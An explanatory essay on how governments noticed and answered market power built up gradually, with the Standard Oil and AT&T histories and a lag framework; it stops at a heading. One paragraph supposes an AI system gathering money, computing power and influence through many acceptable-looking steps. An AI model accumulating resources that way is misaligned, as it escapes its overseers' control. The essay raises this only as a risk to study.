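# Antitrust responses to market power built up gradually, and what they suggest about AI

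## What market power is and how to time a response to it

Antitrust law, which most countries outside the United States call competition law, limits how companies may gain and use power over the markets they sell in. The main American statute is the Sherman Act of 1890. Many of the best-known cases concern companies that became dominant gradually. They bought rivals one at a time, signed exclusive contracts, cut prices or bundled products, and most of these steps were lawful, or useful to customers, at the time. Standard Oil grew this way in the 1870s. Government plaintiffs accuse Google, Meta, Amazon and Apple of something similar, and suits against all four are still running in December 2026.

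The cases are a long record of how soon governments notice power that builds up in small steps, how soon they act, and how long it takes before anything changes. Understanding them requires a few ideas from economics and law.

### Measuring market power

Market power is the ability to keep prices above the competitive level, or quality below it, without losing so many customers that doing so becomes unprofitable. The condition about lost customers follows William Landes and Richard Posner's 1981 definition, which *The Economic Rationale for Antimonopoly Law and Policy* quotes.

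Suppose competition holds the price of a product at $10. One more unit costs $8 to make (its marginal cost), and the other $2 goes toward rent, machinery and other fixed costs. A company that sells 1,000 units a month has $2,000 left to put toward those fixed costs. If it raises the price to $12, it has $4 left from each sale, so the increase is profitable as long as it still sells more than 500 units a month. The company has market power if it sells 700, but not if it sells 400, in which case it will probably have to bring the price back down.

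Economists often express the markup as the Lerner index, which is the price minus the marginal cost, divided by the price. In the example, the index rises from 0.20 to 0.33. A high margin proves little by itself, partly because the index is above zero even at the competitive price. The antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp (2025), in *The Enigmas of Monopoly Power*, cites an estimate that prices across US manufacturing averaged 40 to 50 percent above marginal cost. That range includes the example's $12 price, which is 50 percent above marginal cost, yet not every manufacturer is a monopolist.

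Almost every seller has a little market power. The U.S. Department of Justice's 2008 report *Competition And Monopoly*, which the department withdrew in 2009 after a change of administration, gives the example of a dry cleaner whose customers will pay slightly more to avoid walking an extra block. Monopoly power, the kind that matters under the Sherman Act, is a large and lasting degree of market power.

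Courts can rarely observe what the competitive price would have been, so they usually infer monopoly power from a company's market share and from entry barriers, which keep new rivals out. In the 1945 Alcoa aluminum case, still the classic guide to shares, Judge Learned Hand wrote that 90 percent is enough, 60 or 64 percent is doubtful, and 33 percent is not enough. Later courts have mostly looked for a share between 65 and 80 percent. When a federal court ruled against Google in August 2024, it relied on a share of over 89 percent of general search. According to the Congressional Research Service's *District Court Holds That Google Unlawfully Monopolizes Online Search* (2024), the barriers the court identified included high capital costs, Google's brand, its control of the main distribution channels, and scale. Scale matters in search because more users supply more data, which improves the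 results and attracts still more users.

A large market share can overstate a company's market power if rivals can expand. Hovenkamp notes that a company with 90 percent of a market has no power over price if its competitors can instantly, and at no cost, replace whatever output it withholds. If competitors cannot expand at all, even a fairly small company can raise the price. Market share is an especially unreliable measure of power for digital products, where serving one more user costs almost nothing.

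Direct evidence of high prices sometimes exists. Bloomberg Government's *Google Loses US Antitrust Suit On Search Deals for Defaults* reports that the judge in the Google case found the company had raised the price of text ads "without any meaningful competitive constraint." Meta's apps, however, are free, so the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, argued that more advertising amounted to a higher price and that Meta's profits were a sign of monopoly. Judge James Boasberg rejected both arguments in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025). He found that the ads had become more relevant as they became more numerous, and that high profits could just as well come from good management or from risky investments that paid off.

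All of these methods except the direct ones depend on how the market is defined. Courts include products that buyers treat as reasonable substitutes, and which products they include can decide a case. In the 1950s the chemical company du Pont made almost 75 percent of the cellophane sold in the United States, but cellophane was less than 20 percent of all flexible packaging, according to the 1956 Supreme Court opinion on FindLaw. The Court chose the wider market, and du Pont won. Critics call this reasoning the "cellophane fallacy." A monopolist raises its price until customers begin to look elsewhere, so some products may seem to be substitutes only because the price is already too high.

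### What US law forbids

Being a monopoly is legal in the United States. The Congressional Research Service's *The Distinction Between Monopoly and Monopolization in Antitrust Law* (2006) explains that the law does not recognize a "no fault" offense, so a court must find wrongful conduct as well as monopoly power. The usual justification is that the hope of monopoly profits gives companies a reason to invest and invent, and that punishing those that succeed would discourage companies from competing.

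The standard test for the offense of monopolization comes from United States v. Grinnell Corp., which the Supreme Court decided in 1966. Grinnell, a maker of sprinklers and plumbing supplies, controlled three companies that ran central alarm stations. Staff at the stations received signals from customers' buildings around the clock and sent out guards or called the fire department. Together the three companies had over 87 percent of the national business in stations that insurers had accredited. The largest, American District Telegraph (ADT), had 73 percent.

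The opinion on FindLaw describes how the companies became dominant. In 1906 and 1907 they signed agreements that divided up services and territories. Over the years ADT bought 27 alarm companies, and another of the three, Holmes, bought three more. When one buyer makes many purchases that are each too small to matter alone but together create dominance, they are now called serial acquisitions. ADT lowered its rates where it had competition and raised them substantially on renewal in cities where it had none. In 1953 Grinnell, which had been preparing to enter the alarm business itself, bought control of ADT instead. The government sued in April 1961.

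Under the Court's test, a plaintiff must show that the company has monopoly power in a relevant market and that it gained or kept that power willfully, rather than growing through "a superior product, business acumen, or historic accident."

The justices could easily apply the second requirement in Grinnell because the companies had divided the market in writing and the purpose of the scheme was plain. It is much harder to apply to a company that leaves no such documents. *Making Sense of Monopolization*, a law review article, objects that almost any growth is willful, since virtually every business tries to win share from its competitors. Another article, *The Morality of Monopolization Law*, argues that courts have fallen back on "empty labels" such as "anticompetitive" to separate fair from unfair conduct.

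Anticompetitive conduct is harder to recognize when a company grows gradually. Someone looking at ADT's purchase of one alarm company, or at one price cut to match a competitor, would see ordinary business. Each step has its own plausible explanation, and the effect on competition comes from the steps combined. A company can also offer a good product and engage in exclusionary conduct at the same time. The court in the Google case accepted that Google's search engine was better than its rivals' and that phone and browser companies chose it partly for that reason, but still found that the contracts making Google the default were unlawful.

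Timing is also a problem, because a company's early steps usually come before it has monopoly power and so fall outside the main offense. A plaintiff can allege attempted monopolization, but must then prove a specific intent to monopolize and a dangerous probability of success. Waiting is risky too. The FTC sued Meta at the end of 2020 over its purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014, both of which the agency had let through. Judge Boasberg held that the statute the FTC was using required it to prove that Meta had monopoly power at the time of the trial. The agency therefore lost whether or not Meta had been a monopolist when it made the purchases, as the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell explains in its summary. The FTC is appealing, according to MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026). If the ruling stands, the agency could lose some cases because the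 company does not yet have monopoly power and others because the company no longer has it by the time of trial.

### Who can respond, and how a case proceeds

Legislatures can respond to market power by passing laws, either general ones like the Sherman Act or rules for a single industry. They can also set up merger control, in which officials review one company's purchase of another, usually before it closes and only above a size threshold. Most of the other responses go through the courts.

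The American Economic Liberties Project's *What You Need to Know About Section 2 of the Sherman Act* (2020) lists who can bring a monopolization case. The group campaigns for tougher enforcement, but its account of the procedure is conventional. The Justice Department can sue to stop the conduct and to recover three times what the government lost as a customer. The FTC can issue orders or go to court. State attorneys general can sue on behalf of their states or residents. Competitors, customers and suppliers can also sue for triple damages if they can show the kind of injury the law requires. Several of these plaintiffs often pursue the same company at once, so a company can still face a case when one agency does not act.

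A government case normally starts with an investigation, in which the agency can compel a company to hand over documents. The agency then files a complaint. The company asks the judge to dismiss it, and if that fails, both sides collect evidence from each other in discovery. Either side may then ask for summary judgment, a ruling that the facts are clear enough to decide the case without a trial. If the case goes to trial, the judge decides whether the company broke the law, and the losing side can appeal.

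The Meta case went through nearly all of this. The judge dismissed the first complaint in 2021, allowed an amended one in 2022, largely denied both sides' requests for summary judgment in 2024, and held a trial of more than six weeks in 2025. By then Meta's fiercest rival was TikTok, which neither of the judge's first two opinions had mentioned.

After the government wins an antitrust case, the court may need separate proceedings to decide the remedy. The government sued Google over search in 2020, and the 2024 decision found that Google had broken the law but left the remedy to a later phase.

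Most antitrust cases end before trial, many of them in a settlement. When the government settles, it usually uses a consent decree, a settlement that a court enters as a binding order. This saves years of litigation, and the company generally admits no wrongdoing. The two sides negotiate the terms, which can range from a short list of banned practices to a breakup.

### What a remedy can change

A structural remedy changes what a company owns, usually through divestiture, in which the company must sell or spin off part of itself. A conduct remedy changes what a company may do but leaves it whole. It may ban the practice that broke the law, ban similar practices that could have the same effect, or require the company to do something new, such as connecting rivals to its network. Many orders combine the two.

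In the chapter on remedies in its withdrawn report, the U.S. Department of Justice leaned toward conduct remedies in monopolization cases. It reasoned that recently merged companies can still be split along the boundaries between the original companies, while breaking up a company that grew as a single unit may destroy real efficiencies. Conduct orders are also easier to adjust later. According to the same chapter, the main criticism of these orders is that they stop the behavior but leave the accumulated power in place. They also need supervision, and in a fast-moving market an order can end up prohibiting practices that companies have already abandoned.

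Companies that grew through serial acquisitions fall between these cases. The boundaries between the acquired businesses fade as the owner merges staff, systems and customers. In Grinnell, the trial court ordered the parent to give up its stakes in the three alarm companies. The Supreme Court agreed but found this insufficient, since ADT alone would keep 73 percent of the business and had no accredited competitor in 92 of its 115 cities. It told the lower court to determine which parts of ADT should also be divested.

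### Three lags and a date for dominance

Economists who study monetary and fiscal policy divide the delay between a problem and its solution into stages, and antitrust delays can be divided the same way. The recognition lag is the time from the start of dominance to the first official inquiry into it. The action lag is the time from that inquiry to the suit or law that led to a remedy. The remedy lag is the time from that suit or law to when the remedy takes effect.

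Under these definitions, the action lag runs from the first investigation, even if the agency drops the matter and returns years later. The FTC closed an inquiry into Google in 2013 without suing, so the years before the Justice Department's 2020 suit count as delay in acting, not in noticing. A failed suit does not end the action lag. A remedy is in force once the order takes effect, even though competition may take much longer to return, if it returns at all.

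Inquiries, suits and orders are dated, but dominance has no official start date, so measuring the recognition lag requires a rule for when dominance began. One workable rule is to use the first year in which a reliable estimate gives a company more than half of its market. Half is a reasonable minimum because, as of 2008, the Justice Department knew of no court that had found monopoly power at a lower share. But most courts require considerably more than half, so the rule dates dominance earlier than a judge probably would and makes officials look somewhat slower.

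The rule also depends on how the market is defined, which can be disputed. Meta had about 30 percent of the time Americans spent on a group of apps that included TikTok and YouTube. With YouTube left out, the FTC's expert put its share at 54 percent. Under the half-the-market rule, Meta is dominant in the narrower group but well below the threshold in the broader one. The result also depends on the measure and the data used. In the narrower group, the same expert put Meta's share of daily users at 62 percent, while its share of time spent was 42 percent in a different dataset.

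Older cases, by contrast, have too few numbers. Reliable market shares often exist only because someone had to produce them for a later court case. The Supreme Court's figures for the alarm business are from 1961, more than fifty years after the companies first divided the market. They show that Grinnell's group was dominant by then, but its share may have exceeded 50% decades earlier. A recognition lag is therefore better read as a range than as a precise number of years, and a difference of a year or two between companies' lags means very little.

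People who study AI risk ask about these delays because an AI system might also gather money, computing power and influence through many steps that each look acceptable. Antitrust history includes more than a century of cases, with known dates, in which institutions had to decide when such steps had together become a problem.

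## Standard Oil, 1870 to 1911

Standard Oil dominated American oil refining from the late 1870s until the Supreme Court ordered its breakup in 1911. The word "antitrust" comes from the Standard Oil Trust of 1882.

John D. Rockefeller entered the oil business in 1865 and incorporated the Standard Oil Company of Ohio with his partners in 1870. It refined crude oil, mainly into kerosene for lamps. Refineries were cheap to build, and well over a hundred companies competed. John Archbold, a senior Standard executive, later testified that the company did about 10 percent of the country's refining in 1870. By 1880 it had acquired at least 80 percent of US refining capacity, according to *Technological Innovation and Monopolization* (Scherer 2005).

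Other estimates from these years measure slightly different things. *Predatory Price Cutting* (McGee, 1958) cites trial testimony that Standard refined 90 to 95 percent of US output in 1879, a figure that includes companies "in harmony" with Standard as well as those it owned. Archbold thought the share in 1888 was probably 75 percent. The government's complaint alleged that Standard controlled 90 percent of the whole oil business, from production to sales. Chief Justice Edward White summarized that complaint in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Standard Oil Company of New Jersey v. United States* (1911), but did not list the figure among the facts he considered proved. On any of these estimates, Standard had more than half of American refining by the end of the 1870s.

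### How the company grew

Standard grew mainly by buying competitors. By the government's count, which McGee quotes, it acquired 123 refineries, 24 pipeline companies and 64 companies that only sold oil products. About half of its acquisitions came after 1879. It dismantled at least 75 of the refineries and eventually produced far more oil than before in 20 plants. Rockefeller usually gave the former owners stock, so they could share in the monopoly's profits, and most of them went on managing their old businesses.

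Buying one competitor was legal, as the government's lawyers later conceded, and no agency reviewed purchases in advance.

Railroad rebates made the purchases easier. A rebate was a refund, usually secret, of part of the published freight rate. Standard began receiving rebates in 1868, according to *Were Standard Oil's Railroad Rebates and Drawbacks Cost Justified?* (Crane 2012). The railroads had some reason to offer them. Executives of the Lake Shore Railroad claimed that a guaranteed sixty carloads of oil a day would let them run trains carrying nothing else. A car could then make the round trip from Cleveland to New York in ten days instead of thirty, and the railroad would need to invest $300,000 instead of $900,000.

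In some later years Standard also received drawbacks, which were payments on oil that its competitors shipped. The most extreme plan of this kind was the South Improvement contract of 1872, between the major railroads and one large refiner in each refining center. In Crane's example, the nominal rate was $2.00 a barrel. The favored refiner would get back 50 cents on each barrel it shipped and another 50 cents on each barrel an independent refiner shipped. If each shipped 100 barrels, the independent would pay $200 and the favored refiner would pay a net $100.

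The plan collapsed before any railroad paid a rebate under it, but Cleveland's independent refiners quickly began selling out to Standard once they learned of it. The government later charged that by 1872 Standard had acquired all but three or four of the city's 35 to 40 refineries. Standard replied that some of the sales came in late 1871, before anyone had signed the contract. Crane finds this unconvincing, because the parties had already settled the terms by then and rumors of the deal had spread, so expecting the plan was enough to make the independents sell.

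According to *Rethinking the Economic Basis of the Standard Oil Refining Monopoly* (Priest, 2012), Standard monopolized refining first, then took control of the gathering pipelines that collected crude from the wells, and later of the long trunk pipelines to the East Coast. An independent refiner without its own pipeline might then have to rely on a competitor to deliver its crude.

Standard charged different prices for kerosene in different towns. The journalist Ida Tarbell collected evidence that it charged high prices where it had no competition and cut them where a competitor appeared. Its agents also found out which dealers had ordered from competitors and pressed them to cancel. *Revisiting the Revisionist History of Standard Oil* (Leslie, 2012) quotes agents in Portland who warned dealers in South Bend, Washington, that the next carload of a competitor's oil would have to sell at half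 its cost. Standard also ran some kerosene wagons under other names so that they appeared to belong to independent sellers.

By the early 1880s Rockefeller and his associates had companies in many states, and some states did not allow a corporation to own stock in a company based elsewhere. The trust agreement of January 1882 got around this by having the stockholders of 40 companies give their shares to nine trustees in exchange for trust certificates. The trustees could then run all the companies as a single business without any of them owning the others. Sugar refiners and whiskey distillers copied the arrangement, and "trust" soon became a popular word for any large business combination.

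### Early notice and missing tools

Officials noticed Standard before the trust existed. In 1879 a New York State Assembly committee led by Alonzo Barton Hepburn investigated the railroads and reported on the terms they gave Standard. The Justice Department economist Werden writes in *How Chief Justice White Hampered Development of Limiting Principles for Section 2* that this report first drew public attention to the rebates and drawbacks. The committee wrote of the "colossal proportions to which monopoly can grow under the laws of this country."

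The recognition lag was short. Standard's share of American refining passed half sometime between 1870 and 1879, so officials took less than nine years to begin an inquiry, and perhaps only two or three.

The committee could publish its findings but could not order Standard to do anything. In April 1879 a Pennsylvania grand jury indicted Rockefeller and eight others on state charges similar to what federal law would later call monopolization, but a compromise ended the case in 1880. In 1881 the journalist Henry Demarest Lloyd brought the issue to a national audience in the *Atlantic Monthly*. He wrote that Standard had gained its monopoly "by conspiracy with the railroads" and that the New York Central Railroad had paid it millions of dollars in rebates. The trust agreement followed less than a year later.

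Existing law did not cover most of what Standard had done. Judges could refuse to enforce a contract that unreasonably restrained trade, but Chief Justice White later noted that the common law (rules that judges had developed case by case) did not prohibit a private person from creating a monopoly. A railroad that gave discriminatory rebates could be breaking the law, but Crane notes that a shipper generally faced no liability for accepting them until 1903.

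Prosecutors had more success against cruder conduct. In 1886 a grand jury in New York State indicted two officers of Vacuum Oil, a member of the trust, for conspiring against a competitor in Buffalo. The indictment alleged that they had bribed an employee to sabotage the competitor's refinery so that it would "blow up." The refinery did not explode, but a jury convicted both men. Neither this case nor a lawsuit over the same events broke up the trust.

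### The making of the Sherman Act

Trusts became a national political issue in 1887. Newspapers accused them of crushing small competitors, and President Grover Cleveland criticized them in his annual message to Congress that December. The House ordered an investigation in January 1888, and its hearings on Standard dealt largely with railroad rates. Both parties opposed trusts in their platforms that year.

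Senator John Sherman introduced his bill in December 1889. In the debate he cited a case in which a railroad charged a small refiner 250 percent more than Standard and paid the whole difference to Standard. The Senate Judiciary Committee then rewrote the bill. Section 1 of the final act prohibited contracts and combinations "in restraint of trade." The committee added Section 2, which made it a crime to monopolize or attempt to monopolize any part of interstate or foreign trade. Offenders faced a fine of up to $5,000, a year in prison, or both. Section 4 let the federal government sue to stop violations.

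Senators disagreed about what "monopolize" covered. When John Kenna asked whether a company could break the law by succeeding through superior skill, George Edmunds, the committee's chairman, said it could not. George Hoar, who helped draft the act, said that a monopolist prevented others from competing fairly, and gave "buying up of all other persons engaged in the same business" as an example, so at least one drafter had growth through purchases in mind from the beginning. The Senate also rejected an amendment that would have limited Section 2 to people acting together, which meant a single company could violate it.

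The Sherman Act became law on July 2, 1890, but it did not say how many competitors a company could buy, or how courts should treat a series of individually lawful purchases. The first judge to consider a Section 2 claim, in 1892, called Congress's meaning "not very clear." In 1895 the Supreme Court let the sugar trust keep refineries it had bought, reasoning that manufacturing was not interstate commerce. Standard's lawyers later relied on that decision.

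### Ohio's victory and New Jersey's holding company

Ohio acted against Standard before the federal government did. The state's attorney general challenged the Ohio company's right to take part in the trust, using quo warranto, a procedure in which a state asks a court to decide whether a corporation has exceeded its legal powers. On March 2, 1892, the Supreme Court of Ohio ruled against the company and declared the trust agreement void.

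The trustees announced that they would dissolve the trust, but they kept control of the companies. According to the federal government's later complaint, they transferred their stock in 64 of the 84 companies they controlled to some of the other 20. The nine trustees, their families and close associates owned most of the stock in the companies that received these shares. Ohio's attorney general began contempt proceedings in 1897, arguing that the trust had never really dissolved.

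New Jersey provided a more durable solution because it had changed its corporation law to let a company hold stock in companies from other states. In 1899 the group raised the capital of the Standard Oil Company of New Jersey from $10 million to $110 million and exchanged about $97 million of its new stock for shares in the other companies. The New Jersey company became a holding company, one that owns controlling shares in other companies, and could do openly what the trustees had done under the 1882 agreement. Ohio had won its case but could not stop another state from giving Standard a legal way to stay together.

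### Tarbell, the Bureau of Corporations and the federal suit

Tarbell's history of Standard ran in *McClure's Magazine* from November 1902 to October 1904 and then appeared as a book. Much of her evidence came from earlier state investigations, so officials had known about many of the practices for years. She put the evidence together and showed a pattern. Leslie credits her with shaping much of the government's later case.

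Congress also expanded the federal government's ability to investigate large companies by creating the Bureau of Corporations in 1903 to study those engaged in interstate trade. The bureau examined Standard from 1904 to 1906, and in its 1907 report on the industry's prices and profits it challenged the company's claim to have made oil cheap. By then the government had sued, filing its complaint in a federal court in Missouri on November 15, 1906. The complaint named more than 70 companies and partnerships and seven individuals, including Rockefeller.

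The two sides disagreed about how to judge a company that had grown in small steps. Standard's lawyers argued that its acquisitions were "separate transactions extending over a long period of years" and made up an insignificant part of the business by the time of the suit. They claimed that the group had built most of the plants it owned in 1899. They also argued that every purchase of a competitor's property ends that property's use in competition, so this alone could not make a purchase illegal. The government replied that this reasoning would let a company that could buy one competitor buy all of them. It argued that an act that was lawful in isolation could become unlawful as part of a larger scheme.

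The evidence filled 23 volumes and about 12,000 pages. Four judges ruled for the government in a decree dated November 20, 1909 (U.S. Circuit Court for the Eastern District of Missouri, *United States v. Standard Oil Company of New Jersey*, 1911). The Supreme Court heard arguments twice before upholding most of the decree on May 15, 1911.

Chief Justice White held that the Sherman Act prohibited only unreasonable restraints of trade, a standard known as the rule of reason. He then considered Standard's growth as a whole. He found that combining so many companies under one owner created a presumption that Standard meant to keep its dominance by something other than normal growth, and that its conduct confirmed this. As evidence, he cited Standard's gradual takeover of transport, its division of the country into sales districts, and its "tardiness or reluctance" in obeying the Ohio court. He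 used events from before 1890 only to show intent. He called the testimony a "jungle" and did not decide whether each old accusation was true.

White wrote that an order to stop particular practices would usually be enough, but that here the combination itself was the violation. The decree therefore barred the New Jersey company from controlling its subsidiaries and required it to return the subsidiaries' shares to its own stockholders.

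About 32 years passed between the Hepburn inquiry and the breakup. If the action lag ends with the 1906 suit, it was 27 years and the remedy lag about five. If it ends with the Sherman Act, the action lag was 11 years and the remedy lag 21. The Ohio judgment came before the 1906 suit, but Standard remained a single business after it.

### The dispute over predatory pricing

Historians and economists still disagree about whether Standard's growth harmed anyone. For decades the usual view was that Standard had relied on predatory pricing, selling below cost to drive out competitors and then raising prices. Congress partly had Standard's price cuts in mind when it restricted price discrimination in the Clayton Act of 1914.

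McGee challenged this view in 1958, first on logical grounds. Suppose kerosene costs 10 cents a gallon to make and sell, and a company with 75 percent of the market cuts its price to 8 cents. For every 1,000 gallons sold, that company loses $15 on its 750 gallons, while its competitors together lose $5 on the other 250. If customers switch to the cheaper seller, the gap grows. Competitors can also shut down until the price rises, and even if they go bankrupt, someone else can buy their plants. Buying the competitors avoids these losses and lets the buyer charge monopoly prices right away.

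He then looked through the trial record for testimony about every refinery that Standard was known to have bought, and found few references to price cuts against refiners. Among businesses selling oil to stores and households, he counted fewer than ten small dealers whose sale or disappearance seemed related to local price cutting. Some of those who complained had done well. Hisgen Brothers, for example, increased its share of the oil business in Springfield, Massachusetts, from 21 percent in 1904 to 30 percent in 1905. In Cleveland, the number of independent kerosene peddlers fell from 115 in 1902 to 40 in 1908, which a witness blamed on Standard's wagons, but the number of natural gas meters in the city rose from zero to almost 84,000 over the same years.

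Leslie argues that McGee concluded too much from this. A lack of evidence of below-cost sales does not prove there were none, and McGee did not compare Standard's prices with its costs. Leslie also objects to McGee's handling of disputed testimony. A former Standard employee said that a price war had driven a dealer in Paris, Illinois, out of business, and a current employee denied it. McGee reported the denial without establishing which of them was right. But Leslie also overstates the ruling when he says that the Supreme Court found Standard guilty of predatory pricing. The passage he cites comes from White's summary of the government's accusations.

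McGee's case is strongest for refining, where Standard had its monopoly and where purchases explain most of its growth. It is weaker for local kerosene sales, where the testimony is contradictory and nobody has the cost figures needed to settle it. His article still had a large influence on the law. Dalton and Esposito (2007), who re-examined the same trial record in *Predatory Price Cutting and Standard Oil*, call that influence "astonishing." In 1986 the Supreme Court cited McGee and others for a consensus that companies rarely try predatory pricing and even more rarely succeed. Leslie reports that after that, plaintiffs generally lost such claims before trial.

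McGee wrote that his study was "not a verdict of acquittal" for Standard and that anyone who wanted to explain its monopoly should start with mergers.

### Railroads and the source of Standard's power

Mergers alone don't explain how Standard kept its market power, because refineries were cheap to build and high prices should have attracted new ones. Granitz and Klein (1996), in *Monopolization by "Raising Rivals' Costs"*, argue that the barrier was in transport. The main oil-carrying railroads had agreed to keep rates high and divide the traffic among themselves, but each could gain by secretly offering discounts to win more than its share. Because Standard shipped so much of the oil, it was able to prevent this by moving shipments from one railroad to another until each had its agreed share. In return, the railroads charged other refiners more, which encouraged them to sell out to Standard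 and discouraged anyone from building a new refinery.

On this account, Standard had no market power of its own in refining, and it lost control over prices whenever the railroads' agreement broke down. If so, Standard's share of refining was a poor measure of its power, and the Hepburn committee was right to begin with the railroads. Priest calls this account the dominant theory but proposes a different one.

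Others defend the rebates as ordinary volume discounts. Klein (2012), in *The "Hub-and-Spoke" Conspiracy that Created the Standard Oil Monopoly*, describes Michael Reksulak and William Shughart's view that the railroads were sharing the savings from Standard's large shipments. Crane accepts that some of the savings were real, since Standard provided its own tank cars, did its own loading, and sometimes accepted the risk of fires. But he finds no evidence that the rebates were proportional to the savings, and Standard's lawyers did not argue that they were. Standard also worked to stop the railroads from giving independent refiners similar discounts, which would have been unnecessary if its advantage came only from lower costs.

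### Falling prices and few patents

Standard's defenders point out that oil became much cheaper while the company was dominant. According to a commentary on a Bowdoin College website, the price of kerosene fell from 30 cents a gallon in 1870 to about 6 cents two decades later, while output grew enormously.

Scherer replies that falling prices and growing output are consistent with monopoly. If demand grows and costs fall, even a monopolist may sell more at a lower price. The relevant question is whether prices would have fallen further with competition. The Bureau of Corporations found that the gap between crude and refined oil prices had shrunk most between 1866 and 1872, before Standard could have had much influence. It accepted that Standard's size had brought some savings, but by the 1900s the company's larger competitors had almost the same refining costs. The bureau attributed most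 of the savings to the normal development of a new industry.

Scherer also looked at patents to see whether Standard had been responsible for the industry's technical progress. Refining patents grew fastest before 1870. While Standard was dominant, their number did not grow and stayed below the 1865 to 1869 level. Of 363 refining patents from 1880 to 1900, he could trace only 34, or 9.4 percent, to Standard's main companies. More than half of those were for Hermann Frasch's inventions, which made it possible to produce good kerosene from Ohio's high-sulfur crude.

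The count may be too low, because Scherer's search left out many smaller subsidiaries and some employees may have kept patents in their own names. It also gives major and trivial inventions equal weight. Still, it gives little support to the idea that Standard earned its dominance through invention.

### What competition and the breakup changed

Competition had weakened Standard before the Supreme Court ruled. A commonly cited estimate puts its share of American refining at about 64 percent in 1911, well below its peak. By McGee's figures, its share of crude oil production fell from 33 percent in 1898 to 11 percent in 1906. Producers had opened new fields in Texas, California and elsewhere, and companies such as Gulf and the Texas Company had built their own pipelines. Electric light was beginning to replace kerosene, while cars were creating a market for gasoline, which until then had been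 a nearly worthless by-product.

The decree split Standard into 34 companies, some organized by region and others by function, such as pipelines or refining. Because the New Jersey company distributed the shares to its own stockholders, Rockefeller and his associates at first owned large stakes in all the new companies. Many of the companies also inherited separate sales districts, so they had little immediate reason to compete with each other.

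The breakup did let managers make their own decisions, and this mattered almost immediately. Around 1909 William Burton, who ran production at Standard Oil of Indiana, invented thermal cracking, which used heat to get much more gasoline from each barrel of crude. His company asked headquarters in New York for $1 million to develop the process, but headquarters considered it too dangerous and refused. The Indiana company went ahead once it became independent and later licensed the process widely. Refiners used it to produce 91 million barrels of gasoline between 1913 and 1920.

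Refining patents also began to rise after the breakup. Scherer takes both developments as signs that Standard's dominance had slowed innovation. But rising demand for gasoline would have encouraged new refining methods anyway, since US production of passenger cars grew from 43,000 in 1907 to 356,000 in 1912. The Burton process is stronger evidence than the patent totals, because the same company had the invention before and after the breakup but could develop it only after headquarters lost its veto.

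## AT&T, 1876 to 1984

The American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T) and the Bell companies it controlled ran most of the country's telephones from the late 1870s until 1984. Like Standard Oil, they bought competitors and owned a network that the remaining ones needed, but unlike Standard they had official approval for much of what they did, first as patent holders and later as a regulated monopoly.

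### Patents, equipment and long-distance lines

Alexander Graham Bell filed his first telephone patent application on February 14, 1876, a few hours before Elisha Gray filed one for his own design. Scherer describes how Western Union, the telegraph company, turned down a chance to buy Bell's patent in 1877 and then entered the telephone business with inventions by Gray, Thomas Edison and others. Its telephones were better, and it beat the Bell companies where the two competed directly. But each side feared the other's patent claims, and in November 1879 they agreed to divide the telephone and telegraph businesses between them. Western Union left the telephone business, sold Bell its existing networks and gave Bell rights to its telephone patents. Bell agreed to stay out of telegraphy and to pay Western Union 20 percent of its license revenue until 1896. The Sherman Act would have made such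 an agreement risky, but it was not passed until 1890.

The Bell companies dealt with most other competitors in court. Between 1877 and 1893 they brought roughly 600 infringement suits, and most of the companies they sued promptly went out of business. Only a few cases reached the Supreme Court, which upheld Bell's claims by four votes to three in 1888. Bell also bought shares in Western Electric, a manufacturer that had supplied Western Union and had its own telephone inventions. Bell held a majority by 1883, and Western Electric then sold no telephone equipment to Bell's competitors. A newcomer had to buy equipment from another manufacturer, and Bell could sue the newcomer for using it.

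Bell's most important patents expired in 1893 and 1894. New companies began to offer service, especially in small towns that Bell had not reached, but also in some large cities. By 1902 these independents had 1.05 million telephones and Bell had 1.32 million.

AT&T, which took control of all the Bell companies in 1900, refused to connect competing local companies to its long-distance lines. This made their service less valuable, because a telephone is worth more when it can reach more people. If Bell had 6,000 subscribers in a city and an independent had 4,000, the independent's customers could not call the other 6,000 or Bell subscribers in any other city. The independent could charge less, but it could not build a national network by itself, so it had a strong reason to accept a purchase offer from AT&T. AT&T could also raise money more easily than its competitors, and it bought many of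 them.

Federal and state actions in 1906 and 1907 prevented AT&T from buying two manufacturers that supplied independent telephone companies. By 1913, sixteen states had passed laws requiring telephone companies to connect with each other, although technical incompatibilities undermined some of these laws.

In 1912 Bell had 5.09 million telephones and the independents had 3.64 million. Bell's share had risen only from 56 to 58 percent in ten years, because both sides were growing quickly. The independents' total had more than tripled, which by itself would have made them look healthy.

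### Vail's bargain and the Kingsbury commitment

Theodore Vail, who returned to run AT&T in 1907, believed that telephone service should be a universal monopoly under state or federal regulation. In effect, he offered to accept government oversight in exchange for running a single system without competitors. The Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), the federal railroad regulator, began to exercise some authority over telephones in 1910, but Scherer calls this regulation largely ineffective.

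Vail also worried about antitrust suits, and relaxed some of the company's policies. Western Electric began selling to independents. AT&T lost little by this, because independents still needed its long-distance lines to offer nationwide service, and the formula for dividing the revenue from those calls favored Bell.

AT&T's purchases and its refusals to connect with competitors led to federal antitrust action in 1913. Late that year, in what is known as the Kingsbury commitment, AT&T promised to stop buying competing telephone companies, to sell the controlling stake in Western Union it had acquired in 1909, and to connect its network to competitors that provided suitable lines. AT&T kept Western Electric, its long-distance network and the telephone companies it had already bought.

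The commitment lasted eight years. A change in 1918 let Bell buy a competitor if it gave up an equal number of telephones to independents, so two companies competing in two towns could each end up with one town to itself. Some independents complained that the commitment kept them from selling to AT&T on good terms. In 1921 Congress allowed telephone mergers with regulatory approval, and the Justice Department canceled the commitment. *Injunctive Relief in Sherman Act Monopolization Cases* (Crandall and Elzinga, 2002) says that AT&T's share then grew substantially through ICC-approved mergers.

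Scherer's counts show how the balance shifted:

| Year | Bell telephones (millions) | Independent telephones (millions) | Bell share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1902 | 1.32 | 1.05 | 56% |
| 1912 | 5.09 | 3.64 | 58% |
| 1922 | 9.5 | 4.8 | 66% |

The independents never had more telephones than in 1922. Bell had 13.7 million by 1927, at least 74 percent of the total.

AT&T made another deal like the one with Western Union. In 1926 it sold its radio stations to the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) and agreed to stay out of broadcasting, while keeping exclusive rights to the two companies' pooled patents for nearly all wire telephony. The government challenged the arrangement and settled in 1932, but the revised agreement did little to reduce AT&T's control of telephony.

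### How regulation protected the monopoly

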